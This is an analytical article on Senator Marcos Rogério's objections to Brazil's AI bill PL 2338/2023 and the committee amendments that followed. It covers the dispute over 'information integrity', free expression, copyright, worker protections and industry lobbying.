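# Senator Marcos Rogério's opposition to parts of Brazil's AI bill PL 2338

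## The senator, the bill and the committee

Marcos Rogério da Silva Brito is a Brazilian politician of the right-wing Liberal Party. He has represented Rondônia, a state in the western Amazon, in the Federal Senate since 2019, and its voters elected him governor in October 2026. In 2024 he spoke for the opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the Senate committee that rewrote PL 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. He objected to the bill's provisions on "information integrity" (the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information), which he saw as a threat to free speech. He also disputed its copyright rules and some of the duties it placed on companies. He asked the committee for more time, and supported the bill in December 2024 after the committee had changed the text.

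Rogério did not object to regulating AI in itself. At the committee's meeting of 18 June 2024, he said that nobody can hold back innovation but that the country needs "safeguards, guarantees, security, above all" (Senado Federal, *16ª*, 2024). He added that Europe had legislated early and already had to reform its rules. That example was doubtful, since the EU's AI Act only entered into force in August 2024.

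### Political career

Marcos Rogério comes from Ji-Paraná, in the interior of Rondônia. He worked in journalism for twelve years before entering politics, according to a profile by FPA, the farming caucus in Congress. He has served as the caucus's political coordinator in the Senate. He joined the Ji-Paraná town council in 2009 and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in November 2011. He was still a deputy in 2014, when Congress passed the Marco Civil da Internet. That law set out internet users' rights and, as passed, made platforms liable for most user posts only if they disobeyed a court order.

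He moved to the Senate in February 2019. EveryPolitician, a database that warns of possible gaps and errors, shows a break in his mandate from December 2022 to June 2023. He moved from the centre-left Democratic Labour Party to the Democrats in 2016 and to the Liberal Party in 2022. He chaired the Senate's infrastructure committee in 2019 and 2020, and his colleagues elected him to chair it again for 2025 and 2026. The FPA profile lists infrastructure, energy and agribusiness as his fields, but not technology.

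Marcos Rogério's exact rank in the opposition in 2024 is hard to establish. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news site, called him "leader of the opposition" when it reported the agreement that let the AI bill through committee that December. Rogério Marinho, a party colleague from Rio Grande do Norte, usually held that post. Observatório da Oposição's *Relatório Semanal nº 53*, the opposition leadership's weekly bulletin for 10 June 2024, has Marinho's name at the top. The Senado Federal (2024) then approved a leave of absence for Marinho from 21 June to 17 October, and *Relatório Semanal nº 57*, issued four weeks after nº 53, has Marcos Rogério's name instead.

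Marcos Rogério was very probably standing in for Marinho as opposition leader, and he may no longer have held the title when the committee voted on 5 December. EveryPolitician dates Marinho's return to the Senate to 18 October, seven weeks earlier, and Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that Marinho would "continue" as opposition leader in the new year. Brasil de Fato may have kept using Marcos Rogério's title after it lapsed. Either way, he negotiated over the bill as one of the opposition's main voices.

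Marcos Rogério won the governorship of Rondônia in the first round on 4 October 2026, with 537,370 votes (56.86% of valid votes), according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia no primeiro turno* (2026). The runner-up, Adailton Fúria, had 20.06%. Larrubia (2026), in *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia*, describes the winner as a *bolsonarista*, a follower of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Marcos Rogério takes office on 6 January 2027, a few weeks before his eight-year Senate term would have ended.

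### Where the bill came from and what it does

Brazilian legislators had been proposing AI laws since 2019. The Chamber passed one of them, a 2020 bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and sent it to the Senate. In 2022 the Senate's presidency set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement, and on 3 May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the resulting bill. In January 2024 he told an audience in Zurich that it had "basically" 45 articles, to put a limit on artificial intelligence (Correio Braziliense, 2024). He expected the committee and the full Senate to deal with it by April, but they took until December.

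By then the text was largely the work of Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator from Tocantins. As the committee's rapporteur, he drafted its report and decided which amendments to recommend. He rewrote the whole bill as a substitute text, which he revised several times. At the committee's meeting of 28 November 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), Gomes cited the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a legislature may stifle a technology by regulating it too early or, by waiting, allow damage it can't repair. His answer was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

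That is why the bill sorts systems by risk. The tiers depend on a tool's effect on human life and on fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) explained after the Senate's vote. Congresso em Foco gave examples from the version that went to committee in early December:

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Weapons that act without human intervention; tools that judge personality traits to predict crime; systems that enable child sexual abuse material | Prohibition |
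| High risk | Systems that weigh decisively in student admissions; autonomous vehicles; immigration management; the administration of justice | Permission, with stricter duties |

The bill calls the stricter duties governance measures. They include the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's effects on people's rights that includes steps to reduce harm. According to Congresso em Foco, Gomes focused these measures on high-risk systems after businesses complained of excessive regulation, and he also changed points that raised their costs. The bill still covers systems outside the high-risk list, because Gomes kept what he called a minimum and uniform set of rights and general obligations for all of them.

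Companies therefore have a strong interest in which tier their products fall into. Gomes relaxed the classification rules as the drafts went on. By November 2024, the preliminary assessment, in which a developer works out a system's level of risk before release, was recommended but no longer compulsory. Gomes had also removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk, arguing that most AI systems train on large volumes of data and that the criterion would have covered too many of them.

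The bill does not cover national defence, or people who use AI privately and for no economic purpose. It also does not cover research, development and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real conditions. Projects of public interest can get a simplified regime.

The SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance, would enforce the bill's rules. Brazil's existing sector regulators would each supervise AI in their own field, and the data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate them. Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, preferred this to a single new agency, which he thought could add bureaucracy without protecting people's rights better. He conceded that ANPD would need investment and perhaps a new structure to do the job, which is a real weakness in the design. Within the system, a council for regulatory cooperation would work with the labour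 ministry on guidelines to soften AI's effects on jobs.

Marcos Pontes, another Liberal Party senator, offered a further reason for giving regulators a large role. He told the June meeting that a use that counts as high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow, or the other way round, and that Congress cannot keep amending the law to keep up. He wanted regulators, researchers, companies and civil society to review the categories periodically.

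### The committee

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, known by its Portuguese initials as the CTIA. While presiding over a 2023 hearing transcribed by the Senado Federal, Pontes recalled that the committee had up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' final report and any new ones on the subject. By the time Gomes presented the near-final text on 28 November 2024, the committee had existed for 470 days and the Senate had extended it five times.

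Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party in Minas Gerais, chaired the committee. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, was vice-chair and by his own account presided over most of the early hearings. He signed the Senate's published minutes of the September 2024 hearing as acting chair. In November 2023 he had filed the first amendment to the bill, a complete alternative text.

Marcos Rogério was in an unusual position for an opposition spokesman, because the rapporteur and the vice-chair both belonged to his party and the government's allies on the committee were defending a text that a Liberal Party senator had written. He got on well with Gomes, whom he praised in June as a rapporteur who "has not fallen in love with his report" and was still open to contributions. He had more friction with Viana, the chair, who wanted a vote before the July recess and complained that some senators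 were using requests and late amendments to delay it.

Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party senator from Sergipe and one of the government's allies on the committee, defended the information integrity provisions. His name is easily confused with Marcos Rogério's. Minutes from the Senado Federal record both men as present when the committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, but Pontes was absent.

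Senators disagreed about whether the committee's hearings had given the subject enough discussion. Fabiano Contarato, of the Workers' Party, said in June that ten hearings with more than 80 guests were plenty. Pontes replied that those hearings had dealt with Pacheco's original bill, and that the committee was now considering a different text. The committee then held four more. Gomes later spoke of "dozens" of public hearings, but the official log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), shows fourteen.

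### How an amendment becomes part of the text

Senators file amendments, but the ideas often come from other people. Laércio Oliveira, a senator from Sergipe who filed almost thirty, said in June that a visitor who knows the subject brings a proposal to a senator's office, and the senator turns it into an amendment because that is the formal way to make a suggestion to the rapporteur. The committee then numbers the amendment and passes it on.

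The rapporteur then recommends accepting the amendment, accepting it in part or rejecting it. This is a considerable power, which Contarato called discretionary. When Gomes accepted an amendment, he wrote the change into the substitute text, and the committee voted on that text as a whole. A senator who dislikes the outcome can ask for a separate vote on one amendment or passage. Members can also ask for a review period to study the report before they vote, as Contarato and a colleague did on 18 June.

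According to Viana, reading the report opens a new period for amendments under the Senate's rules. Each new draft could therefore bring more amendments. The committee had received 149 by the time Gomes read the new version on 28 November, and 198 by 3 December.

Marcos Rogério filed seventeen of these amendments: seven on 18 June, four on 3 July and six on 2 December. Gomes accepted number 75 in the version of 4 July but rejected number 74, which would have spared companies from having to name an officer responsible for AI. He accepted number 74 in November. He rejected number 157, filed on 2 December, in the draft of 3 December, but accepted it in full two days later.

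A report from this kind of committee goes straight to the floor, where the whole Senate votes, while most bills might go to another committee first. Viana explained this in June after Alessandro Vieira, a senator from Sergipe, suggested that unhappy colleagues could try again in another committee. Senators can file new amendments at the floor stage, and the rapporteur gives an opinion on those too. They filed 45, numbered 200 to 244. Marcos Rogério filed none of them, so any changes he made to the wording through his own amendments came in committee.

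Once the Senate floor approves a substitute text, any amendments not included in it lapse, as do the other bills under joint examination, in this case seven. The text then goes to the Chamber of Deputies for review. If the deputies amend it, it returns to the Senate, and Gomes told the committee in November that he expected it to return.

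## Information integrity and freedom of expression

Marcos Rogério's main objection to the bill concerned the term "information integrity". The draft defined it as the result of an information ecosystem that supplies "reliable, diverse, and accurate information and knowledge" in good time to promote freedom of expression. The English wording comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that contributed to the jurists' original text and wanted the Senate to pass the bill.

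A definition imposes no duties by itself, so the dispute was really about the articles that used the term. Brasil de Fato published the wording of three passages in the draft of 28 November 2024:

- The list of foundations for developing and using AI in Brazil included information integrity, through the protection and promotion of "reliability, accuracy and consistency".
- Article 15 set the criteria by which regulators could add new uses of AI to the high-risk list. One was a risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism.
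- Article 31 applied to developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. Before selling such a system, they had to take measures to identify, analyse and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to information integrity, among other things.

The government did not regard information integrity as a threat to speech. João Brant, secretary for digital policies in the president's communications office, later defended the concept in *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, a presentation that the Chamber of Deputies published. He pointed out that the UN, the G20 and the OECD all use the concept, and that Brazil was one of 35 countries behind a 2023 declaration on the subject led by Canada and the Netherlands. He said that strengthening information integrity means protecting freedom of expression and access to information. But Marcos Rogério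 wanted to know who would apply such terms to a particular company, a question governments can leave open when they sign a declaration.

### The "ministry of truth" argument

He set out his case on 5 December 2024, shortly before the committee voted. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the verbatim record of that meeting, contains the whole speech. The argument runs roughly like this:

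1. Integrity is a relative concept, and reliability, accuracy and consistency are just as open to interpretation.
2. A law that protects these qualities needs somebody with the power to say which information has them.
3. That somebody would be the state.
4. Brazil would then have a "ministry of truth", or would confirm the one that, in his view, the executive had already created.

Rogério asked who would have the power to decide, then recalled that a government body had recently received the job of judging what is information and what is disinformation. He never quite said that the state would be the judge.

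He didn't name this body, but he very probably meant the office for the defence of democracy that Lula's government set up within the Attorney General's Office in 2023. Its tasks include countering disinformation about public policies, and opponents soon nicknamed it the ministry of truth. The nickname exaggerates its power, because the office acts as the government's lawyer and can ask a court to act against a false claim but cannot decide the case.

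The claim that integrity is relative holds for some information but not all. Zenaide Maia, a senator from Rio Grande do Norte, had just told the meeting that somebody had used AI to fake her face and voice in a request to mayors, and that some of them believed it. She also mentioned fake videos of Drauzio Varella, a well-known doctor, giving advice that could kill people. It is possible to establish that Maia never made the request without first defining truth, but it is much harder to say whether an article about a pension reform, for example, is "consistent" or "reliable". The draft used the same words for both kinds of case.

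Marcos Rogério came close to accepting this distinction. He said that from a technological point of view, accuracy would naturally concern everyone who follows AI. But he objected to the wording on content, which he thought left room for "every kind of interpretation" and every kind of control.

The argument's weakest step is the one from judging to censoring. Articles 15 and 31 were about AI systems and the precautions their makers take. Neither gave officials the power to declare a particular statement false or order its removal. If regulators had used article 15 to classify a system as high-risk, its operator would have had duties such as carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment.

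The proposal still posed some danger to speech. Regulators would have had to decide whether a developer had done enough to protect information integrity, and a company that feared a penalty might have made its system avoid disputed subjects. That is a good reason to object to giving regulators vague powers, but those powers would have fallen well short of letting the government decide what is true.

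### The replies

The government's allies answered his objection in different ways that are hard to reconcile. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator from Pernambuco, spoke before Marcos Rogério on 5 December but addressed the objection directly. He called the disagreement artificial, saying the bill was about whoever produces the AI, not about fake news or the people who spread it. Costa argued that someone who asks a system for an article should get sound and true information.

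This is a good defence of article 31, which placed a duty on developers of generative AI. On this reading, information integrity is a matter of product quality, so a buyer can complain about a chatbot that invents facts, and nobody has to police public debate. This defence is also close to what Marcos Rogério had conceded about technology.

However, Costa's reading does not cover the rest of the draft. The definition described a whole information ecosystem, which is much wider than the output of one product. The high-risk list also included systems that select and promote other people's posts, which directly affect how content spreads. Costa had filed amendment 179 to keep or alter that entry.

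Other supporters of the text contradicted Costa outright. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told the same meeting that the principle of information integrity would help to fight deepfakes, which people use to manipulate others and to spread lies. Viana, the committee's chair, went further just before the vote:

> Only those who manipulate fake news do not defend the integrity of information.

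Viana said this on behalf of every senator on the committee, including Marcos Rogério, who had just spent several minutes explaining why he opposed the wording. Viana questioned the critics' motives but did not answer their question about who decides. His remark also helps Marcos Rogério's case a little, because if one supporter thought the term had nothing to do with fake news and two others thought it was a way to fight it, a regulator could have read the term either way.

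Rogério Carvalho made his case mainly through amendment 189, which would have classed as high-risk any AI that distributes, ranks, amplifies or alters content on a large scale, where the provider's service is open to minors or affects their rights. He was concerned about the effect of these systems on children, and sharing that concern does not require anyone to certify what is true. In the debate on 5 December, he praised Gomes's report, said the remaining differences were not large, and proposed settling them on the Senate floor. He also spoke of a duty to represent people who, unlike organised sectors, have no voice in such negotiations.

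### What Gomes removed and what he kept

Marcos Rogério's amendment 153, filed on 2 December, changed more of the text than any other amendment. Gomes accepted it in part. He took AI systems in internet applications, such as social networks, off the high-risk list, as Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had also asked, and deleted the article 15 criterion on information integrity and all of article 31.

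Gomes argued that the entry on internet applications was "excessively generic" and that its technical imprecision could have unwelcome effects on important sectors, including some tied to fundamental rights such as free expression. On articles 15 and 31, he argued that freedom of expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that nobody should be able to use the bill against it.

A week earlier he had presented the same provisions as an improvement. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for 28 November record him telling the committee that the new approach to high-risk systems would take account of fundamental rights "such as freedom of expression". He added that information integrity could not be separated from the need for free expression with responsibility. The provisions had not become more dangerous in that week, so it is more likely that he changed his mind because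 he needed the opposition's support to pass the bill by agreement.

The deletion in article 15 also had an effect at odds with its purpose, because the criterion had covered risks to freedom of expression as well as to information integrity. If a platform's automated moderation tool began to delete lawful criticism of a mayor, regulators under the November draft could have cited the danger to free expression and political pluralism as a reason to class such tools as high-risk. Marcos Rogério's amendment removed that reason along with the reference to information integrity, which he opposed. He could have asked Gomes to strike out only the words "information integrity".

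According to Zanatta and Rielli, article 15 would still have let regulators identify new high-risk uses based on the likelihood and severity of harm to the people affected. That general test might cover a moderation tool, but it gives regulators less to rely on than an express mention of free speech.

Gomes rejected amendment 154, which he described as dealing with a similar theme. The Senado Federal's official log of the bill shows that Marcos Rogério also wrote this amendment. Gomes kept the end of the opening paragraph of article 42 because it concerned the reporting of serious incidents. He evidently saw less danger in telling the authorities about past harm than in classifying systems in advance.

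Marcos Rogério told the committee that the text he objected to was gone, but this was only partly true. Gomes had kept the definition of information integrity. He had also kept the phrase that Marcos Rogério read aloud to illustrate the problem, which was in the list of foundations and concerned protecting the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Marcos Rogério left out the end of that sentence, which says the purpose is to strengthen freedom of expression, access to information and other fundamental rights.

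Randolfe Rodrigues told reporters that Gomes had only cut a "somewhat confusing" provision and that the principle was intact, according to Brasil de Fato. André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to a coalition of digital rights groups, thought the cuts weakened the bill but might have little effect, since information integrity was still one of the bill's foundations.

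That probably understates the change. A foundation can guide how a judge or regulator reads the other articles, but articles 15 and 31 tied information integrity to a decision somebody had to make or a step a company had to take. Without those provisions, it is hard to see what a developer would have to do differently. The full Senate left these deletions in place on 10 December.

### A recommendation system under the two drafts

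A social network might use AI to choose the next video for a fifteen-year-old, ranking videos by how long they are likely to keep the viewer watching. The November draft dealt with such systems in item VIII of article 14. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) described that item as a rule on algorithms that hold people's time and attention in internet applications, where recommendations can harm them.

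| Question | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system on the high-risk list? | Yes, if it can harm people in the way the item describes | No |
| Must the company carry out an algorithmic impact assessment? | Yes | No, unless another high-risk category applies |
| What rights does the user have? | Information about the use of AI, privacy and non-discrimination, plus explanation, challenge and human review | Information about the use of AI, privacy and non-discrimination |
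| Could regulators impose stricter duties later? | Yes, and they could cite risks to information integrity or free expression | Doubtful, because a new article 77 leaves rules on recommendation that may affect free expression to a specific law |

Both drafts ban AI that induces people to behave in ways that harm their health or safety, or that exploits their vulnerabilities to the same end. If the network's system pushed the teenager towards self-harm, its operator could break that rule whether or not the system was on the high-risk list. If the network also offered a chatbot that summarised the news, article 31 would have applied to the chatbot's developer under the November draft but not the December one.

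As Data Privacy Brasil described it, the item in article 14 concerned attention and harm, so a regulator could have applied it without deciding whether a single video was accurate. The "ministry of truth" argument therefore doesn't justify this deletion, which may have been the most important one for the platforms that it spared from extra duties. Gomes's complaint about vague drafting is a better reason, but he could have addressed it by defining the harms more tightly instead of removing the item.

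He also rejected Carvalho's amendment on services open to minors, arguing that the bill already protected children by banning AI that facilitates sexual abuse material. That ban is important, but it doesn't address feeds that keep fifteen-year-olds awake until three in the morning, since those may contain no illegal material.

### Amendment 157 and the three-part test

Article 77 came from Marcos Rogério's amendment 157. It provides that only "specific legislation" may regulate aspects of how online content circulates that can affect freedom of expression, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. Gomes said he accepted the amendment to prevent readings of the bill that would restrict free expression.

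Marcos Rogério (2024), in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, based the proposal on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that is part of Brazilian law. Paragraph 3 of that article allows states to restrict expression only under certain conditions, which lawyers usually present as a three-part test:

- **Legality:** a clear and express legal rule must provide for the restriction in advance.
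- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction must serve a purpose such as protecting fundamental rights, national security, public order, health or public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction must be strictly necessary for that purpose and go no further than it requires.

Marcos Rogério's case rests almost entirely on legality. He argued that regulators should not be able to restrict speech through *normas infralegais*, the rules agencies issue below the level of statute. This is his best argument. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has said that a law restricting expression must be precise enough for people to know how to comply and must not give officials unlimited discretion. A power to class AI systems as high-risk because they threaten "information integrity" could well have failed that standard.

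The Covenant does not, however, require rules on recommendation systems to be in a separate statute, as amendment 157 asks. It requires a law, and the AI bill would be one once Congress passed it. Congress could have met the requirement of legality by writing clear rules on these systems into the bill.

It is also doubtful that every duty on a platform restricts expression. An order to delete a post plainly does, but a duty to study whether a recommendation system harms teenagers is much less direct, even though the results might later lead the company to change what people see. Amendment 157 treats both the same way because it covers anything that "may affect" freedom of expression. The bill's critics had complained about elastic wording, and that phrase is also elastic. A company could cite article 77 against almost any attempt to apply the bill to its feed, and the courts would have to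 decide how far the article reached.

### Elected representatives and the Supreme Court

The amendment reflected Marcos Rogério's view, stated in his speech on 5 December, that the power to regulate in this area belongs to the people and that their elected representatives are the only legitimate regulators. He had said the same on the Senate floor the day before, when speaking about the Supreme Court. The court was then considering whether the Marco Civil, the 2014 internet law, gave platforms too much protection from liability for their users' posts.

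The court did not share his view of its role. In June 2025 it declared the court-order rule in article 19 of the Marco Civil (unrelated to article 19 of the Covenant) partly unconstitutional, as Democracia Socialista's *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* recounts. Since the ruling, a platform may have to pay damages for many kinds of illegal post if it ignores a simple notice. The judges said their rules would apply until Congress passed new ones.

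Unelected judges had rewritten a rule made by Congress, and Marcos Rogério could fairly see this as proof that he had been right to worry. But his claim that only elected representatives may decide these questions was too strong. Brazil's constitution allows the Supreme Court to strike down statutes that conflict with it, and an ordinary law such as the AI bill cannot take that power away. Article 77 would limit what regulators do under the bill but would do little to restrain the court.

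The ruling also shows a practical weakness in his approach. Senator Rodrigo Cunha of Alagoas had warned the committee on 5 December that if Congress neglected the field, court decisions would often fill the gaps. Article 77 leaves content recommendation to a future law, which keeps one of those gaps open until Congress agrees on that law. Congress did pass a law on digital platforms in 2025, but it was meant to protect children and adolescents and largely did not cover adults' feeds.

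## Regulatory burden, copyright and the influence of industry

Marcos Rogério said much less about what the bill would cost companies than about free speech. On 5 December 2024 he told the committee that regulating AI was necessary, but that the law must not create mechanisms that stop the technology advancing. He added that Brazil should have rules without "the utopia of control". The speech, transcribed in Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), contains no estimate of costs and no example of a company the bill would hurt. By then he thought the text had largely found the right balance.

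He had been more critical at the meeting of 9 July, transcribed in Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024). He said then that he had gone through the draft article by article and found that AI was the smaller part of it. In his view, the rest dealt with online networks as a whole and with disinformation.

This was an exaggeration. In early July the committee had held one hearing on the draft's risk categories and another on its governance rules. According to the Federal Senate's log of the bill, the guests included the banks' federation, a professor of medicine and the founders of AI start-ups, who would have had little reason to attend if the bill were mainly about social networks.

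Still, the complaint explains his amendments better than worry about costs does. Several would have removed a subject from the bill, such as copyright, worker protection or the circulation of online content.

### The economic case made by his colleagues

Two other Liberal Party senators made the economic argument in full. Izalci Lucas, who represents the Federal District and leads Congress's science and technology caucus, told the July meeting that the draft would hold back innovation. He said start-ups and young programmers could do the same work online through other countries. He cited a report by the national confederation of industry (CNI). He also complained that article 1 regulated the technology itself, and said Britain, Japan, Singapore, the United States and Europe took a different approach. He deliberately left fake news aside because he thought it was distracting the committee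 from the use of AI in industry.

Marcos Pontes repeated his June warning that fixed risk categories would soon be outdated, and added that subjective criteria would leave companies unsure how the law applied to them. Heavy restrictions could reduce research, investment and Brazil's competitiveness. These concerns are reasonable but hard to satisfy together, because a law without a list of risk categories has to rely on general criteria, which give officials more discretion.

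Viana, the committee's chair, replied to Izalci that the committee had accepted nine of the confederation's ten points and that the tenth had become controversial. He said senators had to decide, because otherwise the various sectors would want to control the bill. Izalci answered that the committee had heard the technology sector without giving it what it asked for.

### What his amendments changed for companies

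Marcos Rogério's own amendments on these subjects were narrower than his colleagues' speeches:

| Amendment | Subject | Change sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Companies' internal governance | Delete the definition of the officer responsible for AI | Accepted |
| 78 | Exemptions from the law | Alter the exemptions for private use and for research before release | Accepted in part |
| 79 | Scope of the law | Alter the opening of article 1 | Accepted in part |
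| 120 | Algorithmic impact assessments | Reduce the requirements | Accepted in part |
| 151 | Copyright | Remove the rules from the bill | Accepted in part, but the rules stayed |
| 152 | Protection of workers | Remove the provisions | Rejected |
| 158 | Keeping the law up to date | Provide for periodic review | Accepted in part |

Other senators wrote two more amendments in the same field. Gomes accepted Laércio Oliveira's amendment 80, together with 74, so that companies could decide on their own internal governance. He rejected Viana's amendment 155, which proposed free-trade zones for data centres, because tax-free imports might discourage Brazilian equipment makers.

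Some of these changes would affect a start-up that writes software to sort job applications. The research exemption covers its engineers while they train and test the program on old CVs, although data protection law still applies. The exemption ends when they test the program on people applying for a job. The Senado Federal's transcript of 28 November shows that Gomes credited amendment 78 and another by Laércio Oliveira for this exemption and the one for private, non-economic use.

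Once the start-up's recruitment program is on the market, it counts as high-risk because the bill lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The start-up must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, but it does not have to appoint an AI officer. As Zanatta and Rielli explain, the company may choose its own method as long as it evaluates the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review.

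According to the log, Marcos Rogério's amendment 79 changed only the opening of article 1, on the law's scope. On 5 December Gomes announced that he had partly accepted it in a group of six amendments, which together altered article 1 and article 6, on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems. The log lists Pontes's amendment 59 as the one in the group that changed article 6. Marcos Rogério may well have wanted weaker rights for applicants, but amendment 79 is not evidence of it.

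Gomes also grouped amendment 120 with nine others, saying that he had partly accepted all ten to remove "excessive requirements" for impact assessments. He did not explain which senator had obtained which cut. According to the log, the ten amendments came from six authors, all from right or centre-right parties. Marcos Rogério wrote amendment 76 as well as 120, although Gomes attributed 76 to Pontes.

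Gomes described the entries for amendments 79 and 120 as corrections, because he had already changed the text but had failed to mention the amendments. When other senators asked in December for further cuts to the assessments, he refused, saying he had already relaxed the rules considerably in the name of economic freedom.

Amendment 152 was less successful. Zanatta and Rielli quote Marcos Rogério as arguing that the measures to protect workers "create excessive bureaucracy and regulations that could hinder adoption". Little was left to delete by then. They report that on 28 November, at CNI's request, Gomes had removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in drafting impact assessments. Gomes said the remaining text contained minimum guarantees and only guided public policy. It is hard to see how guidelines for the government would create bureaucracy for companies.

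At the same time, Gomes rejected labour amendments from the other side. Humberto Costa, who wrote one of them, told the committee that app workers already lose their accounts without knowing why. He wanted a right to human review of such decisions. The bill may already partly provide this right, since its high-risk list covers dismissal, the management of workers and access to self-employment.

Amendment 158 led to a new article requiring the SIA, the network of regulators, to study periodically whether the law needs updating and issue an opinion. Almost everyone on the committee agreed that the law would age quickly. In July, Viana expected it to last two years, and Izalci said that at this rate they would have to vote again the following week. But the article is useful mainly as a reminder to review the law, because the SIA's opinions do not bind Congress and the regulators would be assessing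 the law that gives them their powers.

### Copyright: the right rules in the wrong law

The bill requires developers to disclose the copyrighted books, songs, articles and images they use to train AI. Rights holders can forbid the use of their works, and commercial developers have to pay for them, with exceptions for bodies such as research institutions, libraries and museums.

Marcos Rogério told the committee on 5 December that he disagreed only with where these rules were placed, not with their content. He was "absolutely in favour" of correcting the violation of people's rights, and he included doctors and lawyers among the victims as well as authors. He argued that the rules belonged in the 1998 copyright law and that moving them to the AI bill would weaken the protection their supporters wanted.

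He gave a legal reason for this. When two laws conflict, judges first ask which one ranks higher, but the copyright statute and the AI law would both be ordinary laws, so neither would outrank the other. Judges can then prefer the newer law, which would be the AI law, or the more specialised one, which on copyright is the copyright statute. A composer suing a developer could therefore rely on one law and the developer on the other.

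This argument has some merit. The 1998 statute allows people to reproduce short passages of a work without permission in some circumstances, and a developer might argue that this covers training. Brazil's rules on drafting legislation also favour keeping each subject in a single law. However, they allow a second law to complement the first if it expressly refers to it, so senators could have dealt with the problem by adding a clause on how the two laws relate. The AI law would also be newer and, on AI training, arguably more specialised, in which case both tests would favour it.

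He proposed a separate bill to amend the copyright statute. He offered to work for its urgent passage, so that Congress could approve it at the same time as the AI bill, which still had to go to the Chamber. He thought this was feasible because nobody disagreed about the content.

That was far too optimistic. Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) reports that ABES, an association of software companies, had joined other business groups in a statement that the copyright requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". Companies that opposed the rules in one bill would very probably have opposed them in another. If Congress had removed the rules and the second bill had then stalled, artists would have been left without those protections.

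The written justification for amendment 151 also fits badly with the speech. According to Zanatta and Rielli, it cited "the complexity of the issue and the need for detailed analysis" as the reason for the rapporteur to take copyright out of the text. The need for detailed analysis would usually be a reason not to vote on a subject urgently.

Pontes had proposed a different division in July. He thought the AI law should cover the databases AI uses, even where the rules concerned copyright, and the copyright statute should cover AI's effects on copyright. On that view, much of what the bill required of developers probably belonged in the AI law, since those rules dealt with training material.

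Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes rejected amendment 151, but according to the official record he accepted it in part, along with six other amendments on copyright. He said he had improved the wording to balance the interests of the affected sectors and avoid undue restrictions on authors' rights. Both accounts make sense, because he adjusted the rules but refused to remove them. Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had not insisted on the amendment, out of respect for the rapporteur's position, and that he expected the subject to return on the Senate floor.

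The government's allies had defended the rules before he spoke. Randolfe Rodrigues pointed out that the constitution protects copyright and said that existing laws, including the Marco Civil, had never provided tools like those in the bill. He read out the names of artists who had signed a letter supporting Gomes's report, including Milton Nascimento, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres.

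Costa argued on economic grounds that every industry needs inputs, and compared the information AI developers use to the iron a metalworks needs. But he said that particular people create this information, and that a company should not be able to take it without paying them or respecting their rights.

This is a good reason to make developers pay, which Marcos Rogério said he supported, but it does not show which law should require payment. Randolfe came closer to answering him, because the failure of existing laws to protect artists is a reason not to wait for another law.

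### Lobbying and the question of authorship

CNI clearly had influence over the bill. Viana said publicly that the committee had accepted most of CNI's points, and Rafael Zanatta, who co-wrote the Data Privacy Brasil analysis, told reporters that CNI "really has significant influence on this project". The clearest example is Gomes's deletion of the worker protections in November. Data Privacy Brasil supported the bill but objected to the attempts to dilute it.

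Industry got only part of what it wanted. The Pulitzer Center reported that CNI and technology companies wanted oversight to cover only risks named in the law, but that Gomes let regulators add new high-risk uses. He also refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA. The industry ministry, which had met CNI about the bill, said that the confederation's proposals "were not fully accepted". By 5 December, Gomes was thanking CNI for indicating that it broadly agreed with the text.

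Technology companies lobbied less visibly than they had during the earlier fight over a bill on fake news, working through associations, law firms and lobbying groups instead of campaigning openly. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders blamed pressure from these companies and from far-right parties for the exclusion of systems that moderate and recommend content. Marcos Rogério's amendments 153 and 157 had brought about that exclusion, but the criticism does not show that a company wrote them.

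People working in or around the Senate told the reporters it was "common knowledge" that technology companies draft amendments for senators. The reporters tried to check this by requesting the Senate's visitor lists for 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, citing data protection, although the Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

Similar amendments are weak evidence of a common author. Marcos Rogério's amendment 74 and Pontes's amendment 67, both dated 18 June, delete the same item from the same article. The two men belonged to the same party, so one office could easily have copied the other, though an outside group may have given both of them the text.

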